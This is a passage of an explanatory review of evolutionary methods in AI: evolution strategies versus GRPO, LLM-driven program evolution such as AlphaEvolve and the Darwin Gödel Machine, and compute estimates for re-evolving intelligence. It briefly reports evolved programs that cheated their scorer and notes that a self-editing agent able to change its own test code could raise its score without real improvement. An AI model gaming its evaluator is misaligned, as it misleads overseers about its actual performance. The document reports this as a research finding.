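The two studies' results differ far more for GRPO than for evolution strategies. Much of the original advantage may therefore come from a weak GRPO baseline, though the studies may also have measured accuracy differently. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared the methods on a newer model with 4 billion weights. After 300 steps, evolution strategies scored higher on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The methods seem roughly equal on the task being trained, and which one scores higher depends on the model and the tuning.

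### What happens to skills that nobody scores

Abdi and colleagues also tested whether training on Countdown damaged other abilities. The evolved model's accuracy on a test of common-sense sentence completion fell to about 10% below its best as evolution continued, while the GRPO model's accuracy stayed stable. Much of this loss came after performance on Countdown had stopped improving.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that this result comes from one model, trained on one task with few examples and checked on one other test, so the model may have overfitted. Hoy and colleagues found a smaller drop in a broader experiment, in which they trained their model on four tasks in turn, with 100 evolution steps for each. The evolved model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On a test of following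 instructions, the evolved model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Their training sets were also small, with 200 examples per task.

Hoy and colleagues explain the side effects as a random walk. Most combinations of weights hardly affect the score, so the noise moves them at random, and the expected distance travelled follows this rule:

(distance)² = α² × d × T/N

Here α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the number of copies tested per step. With the settings used (α = 0.00075, d about 4 billion, N = 30), the formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, which matches the measured distances. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0 and 1.8. Almost all of the change from evolution was therefore movement not directed by the score, even though the model learned the tasks.

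This resembles genetic drift, and as with drift, a larger population slows it. The researchers chose the score and controlled every step, but the score didn't measure general knowledge, so selection did nothing to preserve it.

### EGGROLL and its successor

Larger populations reduce the noise, but they are slow if each copy needs a separate random number for every weight. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues sped this up with a method called EGGROLL. For each weight matrix, it draws one random column and one random row and multiplies them to fill the matrix with noise. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and all the copies can share most of the computation. EGGROLL trained models with a billion weights about a hundred times as fast as the usual method when populations were large. Kaya and Hashemi calculate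 that for a matrix of this size, the simpler noise increases the squared error by only 0.098%.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch using only whole numbers, which ordinary backpropagation can't handle directly. When trained with 1,048,576 altered copies per step, the model needed 3.40 bits per byte to encode unseen text (fewer bits mean better predictions), compared with 3.58 for a backpropagation-trained model with the same number of layers and the same layer width. But the evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the other model had a different design and was trained with a basic form of gradient descent.

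The fine-tuning results were more favourable. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO in the same time on the same hardware. This type of model needs little memory per answer, which lets EGGROLL test many copies at once. On the more common transformer type, the two methods performed similarly. EGGROLL also fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights, for which GRPO needed too much memory in the paper's setup, and raised its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%.

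EGGROLL tests each random direction twice, once forwards and once backwards. LOO-ROLL, Kaya and Hashemi's successor to EGGROLL, tests each direction once and compares the score with the average of the other copies. Given the same running time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better in 11 of 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none. In a model with 8 billion weights, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 65.9% to 80.0%. When both methods used the same number of tests, their results hardly differed, so the gain came from fitting more updates into the same time. Kaya and Hashemi compared LOO-ROLL only with EGGROLL, so their results do not show how it would do against GRPO.

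### Evolution compared with gradient descent

| | Backpropagation | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Needed from the objective | An error that changes smoothly with the weights, or a reward for outputs whose probabilities do | A score for each copy |
| Information per test | A slope for every weight | One number |
| Extra memory | Intermediate signals, gradients and usually the optimizer's records | Random seeds, scores and some temporary noise |
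| Exchanged between computers | One number per weight | One number per copy |

Reinforcement learning narrows the first difference. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, can use any score for a finished answer, even one from a program that only marks answers right or wrong, as long as backpropagation can work through the network that wrote the answer.

Gradient descent is still the clear choice for a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. The error in predicting each word changes smoothly with the weights, and one backward pass uses these errors to compute the slope for every weight. Kaya and Hashemi's formula implies that, in a model with a billion weights, evolution would need about a billion random directions per step to make the error in its gradient estimate as small as the gradient itself.

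Evolution is most useful where backpropagation doesn't work, such as in training networks limited to whole numbers or choosing which layers to connect. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to another such case, spiking networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses.

Evolution strategies are a serious alternative to GRPO for fine-tuning on final answers, especially when memory is limited and many processors are available. The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion weights, so it is unknown how well evolution strategies work on the biggest models. GRPO has a better record of preserving a model's general knowledge. When a model needs to keep that knowledge, developers who use evolution strategies have reason to stop training early and test skills that the score doesn't measure.

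## Evolving code with language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models with fixed weights to evolve programs. The model writes the mutations, as in Lehman and colleagues' work with simulated robots, but the targets are now open questions in mathematics and expensive parts of computer systems.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes its 2023 system FunSearch as the first demonstration that a large language model can help discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem. FunSearch evolved one short Python function at a time. It kept several islands of programs, periodically emptying the worst islands and restarting them with programs from the better ones. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, reports that one such search for a mathematical object tested two million programs and cost $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per program.

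### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced a more powerful successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate its cycle with a program that trains a neural network to classify images:

1. Sample. The system draws a parent program from its archive, along with other programs that may serve as inspiration. In the example, the parent's network classifies 86.2% of images correctly, and an earlier program's network 79.6%.
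2. Prompt. The system puts both programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions for improving the parent. The user can add equations, code or research papers.
3. Edit. A language model replies with a list of replacements, each of which quotes a passage of the parent's code and gives new code for it. In the example, the model doubles the number of building blocks in the network from three to six and adds a penalty on large weights.
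4. Run. The system makes the replacements and runs the new program through the evaluator. It can start with small, easy tests, so that bad programs use little computing time.
5. Store. The new program goes into the archive with its scores, and later cycles may draw it as a parent.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the archive can use islands or a MAP-Elites grid to keep its programs varied. AlphaEvolve at first used two models to suggest edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced better ones.

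Novikov and colleagues compare the system with FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function, up to 10 to 20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Programs per search | Millions | Thousands |
| Goals | One score | One or several scores |
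| Effect of a stronger language model | None | Better results |

Because AlphaEvolve needs far fewer programs, it can afford to spend about 100 hours of computing on scoring a single one.

The user also decides what kind of program to evolve. For a problem in geometry, the candidates could be lists of points, functions that construct the points, or programs that search for good points within a time limit. Novikov and colleagues suspect that construction functions suit symmetrical solutions because short code can produce such solutions. Johnston and colleagues gave a similar reason for the symmetry of their tile shapes. Evolving a search program worked better for less regular solutions.

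### Results in mathematics

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices (square grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, found by a search program that AlphaEvolve evolved. The method taught in schools takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it at two levels handles the 4 by 4 case with 49.

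The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because the method also works when each entry is a block of numbers. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, applying the new method at five levels takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Tech Jack Solutions' *Agentic AI News*, a trade publication, reports that a separate paper has confirmed a 48-multiplication method with rational coefficients, which would remove the need for complex numbers.

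Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems where the goal is to find a mathematical object with the best possible value of some property. One was the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, which involves finding the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of the problems and improved on it on about 20%. Many of the matched answers may already be the best possible.

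These problems suit evolutionary search because the evaluator can be short and exact. If the goal is a large graph with some property, for instance, the evaluator runs each program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. Other mathematicians can check the final object the same way, so they don't have to trust Google or the language model.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions that other researchers have since used AlphaEvolve to get new results on how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain routing and graph problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who has worked with the system, values it for quickly testing whether a proposed inequality has counterexamples, which helps mathematicians decide what to try to prove.

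### Results in engineering

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computer systems. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for scheduling tasks, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another search found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made them 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's mutations, so the search slightly sped up the training of its own mutation operator.

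Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report after one year, lists further uses:

- Google built a circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed into its next generation of AI chips.
- Changes to the database system Spanner reduced the ratio of data written to data requested by 20%.
- An improved program for correcting errors in DNA sequencing made 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants.
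- A neural network for planning the flow of power in electricity grids found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%.

Google chose which projects to report and did not say how many had failed, so we can't tell from the list how often AlphaEvolve succeeds. The figures also have less independent support than the mathematical results. Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026), which should lead to more outside tests.

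### ShinkaEvolve and other successors

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) designed *ShinkaEvolve* to reduce the number of programs a search has to test. It discards new programs that are too similar to earlier ones. This addresses the tendency, measured by Gurkan and colleagues, of language models to keep producing the same structures. It also divides its requests among several language models and learns which ones to use more often. Smith reports that ShinkaEvolve set records on several tasks with as few as 150 programs.

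The code for ShinkaEvolve and *CodeEvolve* (2025) is public. CodeEvolve combines islands with prompts that show the model other good programs to borrow from. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. With equal budgets, it beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, on six of nine. Researchers outside Google can therefore reach some of AlphaEvolve's results, but no one has compared AlphaEvolve and CodeEvolve on equal budgets.

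Two programs can look different and still use the same idea. In *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each program has a plain-language description of its strategy, and the system groups programs by these descriptions. Every ten generations, a language model reads the descriptions and lists which strategies are still improving, which have stalled and which have hardly been tried. When it can, the system also shows the model other programs that solve the test cases the parent fails. Lexicase selection similarly gives specialists a chance to pass on what they do well.

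Luo and colleagues added these features to existing systems and reported an average relative improvement of 20.6% on four problems in computer systems. They ran each setting only three times, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which edits a separate program, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) evolves the system that does the editing. Its name comes partly from the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test, because it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to a realistic AI system will help.

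The candidates are coding agents, each made up of a language model and ordinary code that lets it read files, change them and run commands. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, use the word "scaffold" for everything around the model, including its prompts, tools and memory. In the DGM, only the scaffold evolves, and the language model's weights never change.

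Each run starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Then the following steps repeat:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chance, and having many children lowers it.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, and this copy is the child.
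4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the more promising children go on to larger sets of tasks.

Working agents never leave the archive, so bad luck in one generation can't eliminate a good variant, as it can in a population of fixed size.

Zhang and colleagues scored the agents on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot has shorter exercises in several programming languages. Each run produced 80 new agents.

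| Benchmark | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The Polyglot scores show why a search should end with fresh tests. Chance can easily move a score on 50 tasks by seven points, so the agent with the highest score has probably been lucky. The gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks and 16.5 points on the full set.

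The remaining gain seems to reflect real skill. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent transferred less well, scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench. The improvements also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the initial agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%.

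A programmer might have thought of some of the evolved changes. The agents learned to view and replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues ran two other versions to find out which parts of the design mattered. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, so better agents could not use their skill to improve their descendants. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The other version had no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full DGM beat both versions on both benchmarks.

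The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent shows part of the archive's value. Two agents in this line, the 4th and 56th, scored lower than their parents, yet later descendants surpassed every earlier agent. A search that kept only the highest scorer would have abandoned the line. Lenski and colleagues had seen something similar in Avida, where a harmful mutation came just before the one that produced EQU.

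The evidence comes from few runs because a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The design also depends on the task being programming, since an agent that gets better at writing code should also get better at rewriting itself, while one that gets better at translating poems would not.

### Hyperagents and editable improvement procedures

Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, and no agent could change them. Later systems have made more of the process open to change.

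*Hyperagents* (2026) deals with tasks other than programming. A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains a task agent and a meta agent. The task agent does the work that is scored, and the meta agent modifies existing agents and creates new ones. Because the meta agent is part of the same program, it can also rewrite itself. It can therefore replace its method of proposing changes if that method works badly, even when the task involves no code.

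The Huxley-Gödel Machine, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, evaluates a parent agent by the scores of all its descendants instead of its own score alone. A mediocre agent can then remain a parent if its descendants do well.

Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, used a self-editing agent to design optimization methods. They report that their system, HADA, produced better methods than recent human-designed ones in three areas. But they took its parent-selection rule from the DGM and Hyperagents, so people again decided which candidates would tend to reproduce.

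### How much evolution contributes

The language model in these systems could write many good programs without evolution. The simplest test is independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone and the researchers keep the best. This still involves selection, but no program inherits anything from another.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually give evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs. This favours evolution, because its prompts contain the parent program and parts of the archive and so take more computing. Oved and colleagues instead counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Each evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for each independent sample.

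The researchers compared independent sampling with three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. Each system ran 40 times on each task, and in each run the language model GPT-5 mini wrote 200 programs. The same model also wrote 8,000 independent programs for each task. The table gives evolution's best score divided by sampling's. Before calculating these ratios, the researchers removed programs that cheated the scorer, one of which had made evolution look five times as good as sampling.

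| Task | Tokens per evolved program, relative to one sample | Ratio at equal numbers of programs | Ratio at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 6.0 | 1.31 to 1.33 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Packing circles in a square | 4.6 | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Planning a data broadcast | 5.8 | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 7.2 | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
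| Scheduling language-model requests | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations and by 23% to 28% in three, all on the Heilbronn problem. In the remaining combination, sampling was slightly ahead, but the difference was too small to pick a winner.

Once the cheating programs were gone, comparing methods at equal numbers of tokens instead of equal numbers of programs made little difference, although Oved and colleagues present it as the main correction. Evolution's lead was already 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations at equal numbers of programs, and switching to tokens reduced the average lead only from 9% to 7%. Removing the cheating programs and choosing different tasks both made more difference.

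The goal in the Heilbronn problem is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think evolution does well here because editing a good program can keep improving it over many steps. A fresh sample has to start over. The last doubling of the number of samples raised sampling's best score by only 1.4%. Even if every further doubling helped as much, sampling would need about 15 more, or over 30,000 times as many programs, to make up its 23% deficit.

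On the other four tasks, a program written from scratch was almost as good as one evolved over many generations. But the size of evolution's lead also depended on the language model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the lead was again large on the Heilbronn problem and small on circle packing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it averaged 30% on the three scheduling and broadcast tasks and was over 50% on the broadcast task.

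The main comparison may also understate what evolution can do. The supply of samples limited the budget, so the comparison used only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' output, and the runs' scores were still rising at that point. Even a small lead can be valuable. AlphaEvolve's reduction from 49 multiplications to 48 is an improvement of only 2%, but mathematicians had not found it in 56 years.

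Smith's experiments suggest that the simplest form of inheritance may be enough. He built an agent that imitated the scientific method to write programs for finding recurring patterns in DNA. It had to state a hypothesis, predict a result, test the code and explain any difference from the prediction. Smith then compared ten versions of this process with repeated single attempts by the same model. Seven did no better, and the full version did worse while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version showed the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt.

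Smith concludes that such systems work by sampling, selecting and recombining what the model learned in training. He tested one scientific problem and did not run a full evolutionary system in this comparison. Still, his results and those of Oved and colleagues give developers reason to try sampling that uses little compute first, and to build an elaborate search only if it does better.

### Where people still choose

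Novikov and colleagues describe the division of labour in AlphaEvolve as people defining "what" and the system working out "how". The choices in AlphaEvolve and the DGM are more mixed than that:

| Choice | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and score | The user writes the evaluator | The researchers picked two benchmarks |
| Starting point | The user supplies a working program | The researchers wrote a simple agent |
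| What can change | The user marks parts of the code | The agent's scaffold |
| Language models | The user can choose them | The researchers chose them |
| What to try next | The language model decides, with the user's instructions | The parent agent decides |
| Which candidates reproduce | The developers wrote the rules | The researchers wrote the rules |
| When to stop | People set the budget | The researchers set a limit of 80 new agents |
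| What to use | People decide what to deploy | The researchers deployed none of the agents |

The first choice can take the most work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals. They often discovered a missing constraint only when they saw the results, and then had to change the experiment.

EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built around 1980, relied on people even more than the DGM does. It could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues write that its success depended heavily on a user who judged the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. In the DGM, benchmark scores replace much of this human judgment, so nobody has to inspect every change. But the researchers still chose the benchmarks, and the scores reflect only the qualities those benchmarks test.

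Developers have begun to let these systems make some of the other choices. AlphaEvolve can evolve the instructions in its own prompts, and it can have a language model grade qualities such as simplicity that are hard to put into a formula. EvoX evolves its rule for selecting programs along with the programs. In HADA, the project that the agent edits includes the code that tests the results. People wrote the first version of that code, but an agent that can edit its own test may be able to raise its score without getting better at the task.

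## Whether evolution could reach general intelligence, and at what cost

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine improve programs for tasks that people choose. General intelligence, roughly the ability to handle nearly any intellectual task that a person can, would be a far more ambitious goal. The usual argument that evolution could produce general intelligence is that it has already done so once, on Earth.

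### The argument from evolution's success

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in 1976 and compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and brains show the same about intelligence. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the argument two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
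2. If evolution did that, people can probably produce AI of at least human level before long, by which he means within centuries.

The second premise relies on evolution's lack of foresight: people can plan, so they should need much less time. Turing gave a similar reason for expecting an experimenter to outpace natural selection. Chalmers admits that someone could reject the argument by holding that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. He also notes that every approach to AI up to 2010, including artificial evolution, had proved surprisingly difficult.

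Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments that draw on the evolution of intelligence. The argument from problem difficulty is that blind evolution found intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method. Engineers could similarly learn from birds that flight was possible, though they didn't get aeroplanes by breeding birds. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the search itself. Only the second argument gives a reason to expect success from evolutionary computation in particular. Both assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

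### The observer-selection objection

All beings who ask how often intelligence evolves live on a planet where it did, whether that happens on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom object that earlier versions of the argument ignored this effect. Estimating the chance of winning a lottery by surveying only the winners would have the same flaw.

Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to illustrate an unsettled question in probability. The answer determines whether our existence is evidence about how likely intelligence was to evolve. In their example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes alone in a numbered room. You learn that your room is one of the first ten, and you have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

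- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%.
- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for there being many people. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The room number cancels this, and the probability of heads is 50%.

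Under the self-sampling assumption, if we reason as though we were drawn at random from all intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Every intelligent being would find that intelligence had evolved on its planet, whether that was likely or not. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where intelligence is common contains vastly more observers like us.

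The argument therefore holds up under self-indication, but that assumption also leads to conclusions many people find absurd. For example, someone who gives even a tiny chance to there being infinitely many observers like them must end up certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom don't settle the dispute, but go on to ask what we can learn from the history of life if self-sampling is right.

### What the history of life still shows

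Our existence guarantees that every innovation needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of them happened twice. Cases where separate lineages evolved the same ability are therefore evidence that the ability is not very hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One captive crow, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food.

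These cases have limits as evidence. An octopus brain might work in a way that could never lead to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can't be extended to other subjects. All the lineages also inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons may have needed extraordinary luck to evolve. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, though Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to do so may prevent others from following, since people have driven many species to extinction.

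Timing gives another kind of evidence. Call an innovation a hard step if its average waiting time is longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence needs n hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Earth took about 4.4 billion years to produce people and may stay habitable for 1.1 billion more, so intelligence arrived after 80% of the available time. Among planets that succeed at all, the share that succeed at least this early is about 0.8ⁿ:

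| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

The economist Robin Hanson obtained the figure for seven steps. The calculation makes dozens of hard steps unlikely, but it doesn't limit how hard each one was. Hanson compares the steps to locks that people must pick by trial and error within an hour. Among those who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours opens after about the same time as one that normally takes a million years.

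The physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same timing. Nothing links the pace of evolution to the lifetime of the Sun, so the typical time needed to evolve intelligence is probably either much shorter or much longer than Earth's habitable period. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter therefore thought it was much longer, and that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

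Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence moderately supports the argument for the period after nervous systems appeared. The hard-step model also implies that at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The evidence is much weaker for earlier steps, such as the origin of life or of neurons. Those steps matter less to a programmer, who can start with simulated neurons, unless real neurons have an important property that simulated ones lack.

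### How much computation evolution used

Even if evolution needed no special luck, repeating it might take too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the cost as follows:

1. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Allowing ten times as many for all animals gives 10²⁵.
2. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. A still more detailed model could take up to 10,000 times as many as the realistic one, and models that treat groups of neurons as units could need only about one per neuron.
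3. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so the simulation has to cover up to a billion years.

They wrote that a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to finish in one year, though the inputs they list give about 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. They concluded that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. *How many neurons are there?*, a survey last updated in 2018, estimates that the world has 10²³ to 10²⁴ neurons, which would lower their figures by a factor of 10 to 100.

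In 2020 Ajeya Cotra made a simpler estimate in a report on when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, give her inputs:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second per animal = 10⁴¹ operations

The number of seconds again equals roughly a billion years. The number of operations per animal is about right for a nematode, a tiny worm that Cotra took as the average ancestor. She treated the total as a soft upper limit on the computation that people would need, assuming that human designers search at least as efficiently as natural selection. She gave this estimate, one of six in her forecast, a weight of 10%.

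Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, while Shulman and Bostrom give a computing speed for a one-year run. Using their inputs and the very simple neuron model, the total for that year is about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations, or 3,000 times Cotra's figure.

### What the estimates leave out

Both estimates include only the activity of neurons. But those neurons evolved in bodies, in a world with weather, food and predators, and a computer would also have to simulate enough of that world for intelligence to be useful.

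Ahuja and Schmidt collect several estimates of the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Nuño Sempere considered worlds as detailed as the video game Minecraft and as a simulation of Earth's atmosphere. Running the hardware for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations for Minecraft and 4 × 10²⁹ for the atmosphere. Both are negligible compared with 10⁴¹, but only if all the animals share one copy of the world. If each of Cotra's 10²¹ animals needed its own copy of Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸.

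At the other extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose estimated 10⁶⁰ operations, assuming that the simulation must track every atom. Ahuja and Schmidt think that one operation per atom per second is far too few, but they doubt that every atom in every human body mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

Ege Erdil started from the energy that Earth receives from the Sun instead of counting organisms. Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information, so a year's sunlight can power only a limited amount of computation. After reducing this limit to allow for inefficiency and for energy that evolution didn't use, he reached 10⁴⁵ operations over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt used the energy efficiency of the human brain instead of the physical minimum, which gives 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations. Using the efficiency of the whole body gives 2 × 10⁴⁰. They warn that a computer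 may need more energy to simulate a process than the process itself uses, so even Earth's whole energy supply might not be enough to simulate Earth.

The figures may also need to be raised if evolution on Earth was lucky and would usually have to run on many planets before one succeeded. Erdil estimated that this could multiply them by up to a million. He also argued that no adjustment is needed if the abilities that matter all arose within the last 10 million years, because his model places the last hard step about 300 million years ago.

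An engineer could also avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection had little to do with intelligence, as in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and bigger brains often used more energy than their benefits justified. Shulman and Bostrom suggest scoring candidates directly on a smooth series of harder and harder intelligence tests, in a world much simpler than the real one. They say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they know of no good way to tell which.

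### The gap to the largest training runs

The largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates as of September 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), puts GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, at about 10²³. The record therefore grew about 5,000-fold in five years, or slightly more than fivefold a year. If it kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach the various estimates after these times:

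| Estimate | Operations | Multiple of the 2025 run | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's energy at the human body's efficiency | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ | 19 |
| Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, very simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 25 |
| Erdil's energy estimate | 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 26 |
| Cotra's estimate with the largest adjustment for luck | 10⁴⁷ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 29 |
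| Every atom | 10⁶⁰ | 2 × 10³³ | 48 |

At this rate the record would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ by September 2026, which takes one year off each row.

The times look short only because fivefold growth is extremely fast, and it can't last for decades. Part of the recent growth came from companies buying more chips, not from chips getting better. If the 2025 run used $100 million worth of computing, Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations would cost $2 × 10²² at the same price per operation, nearly 200 million times the world's annual economic output.

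The possible savings in computation matter more than the growth rate. If a well-designed search could save ten orders of magnitude, Cotra's figure would fall to 10³¹ operations, about six years away at fivefold annual growth. If it could save 25 orders of magnitude, a single modern AI chip could do the work in well under an hour, but nobody believes it could save that much. An estimate that allows for both possibilities is little help in deciding whether evolution from scratch is practical.

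Alexander writes that the premises of Cotra's wider forecast were impressively correct but its conclusion was about twenty years too late. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that estimating the computation needed for general intelligence was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Neither view counts against 10⁴¹ as an upper limit, which can be correct even if people turn out to need far less.

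### Yampolskiy's objection

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reviewed the field's best results and found no case of anyone evolving non-trivial software from scratch without human intervention. He thought that if Darwin had made his discovery today, knowing computer science, he might have predicted that simulated evolution would produce things about as complex as those in nature, which it has not done.

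*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* attributes the lack of evolved software to the shape of the search space. The number of possible programs is vast, and small edits break them so often that the search has no series of small improvements to follow. Yampolskiy gives the same reason for the lack of complex artificial life and of novel engineering designs.

The claim about engineering goes too far, since NASA's evolved antenna was a novel design. The claim about software was much stronger in 2018. The program that Lenski and colleagues traced in Avida had just 60 instructions. AutoML-Zero's later rediscovery of backpropagation is more impressive, though people had chosen the basic mathematical operations and divided each program into setup, prediction and learning parts.

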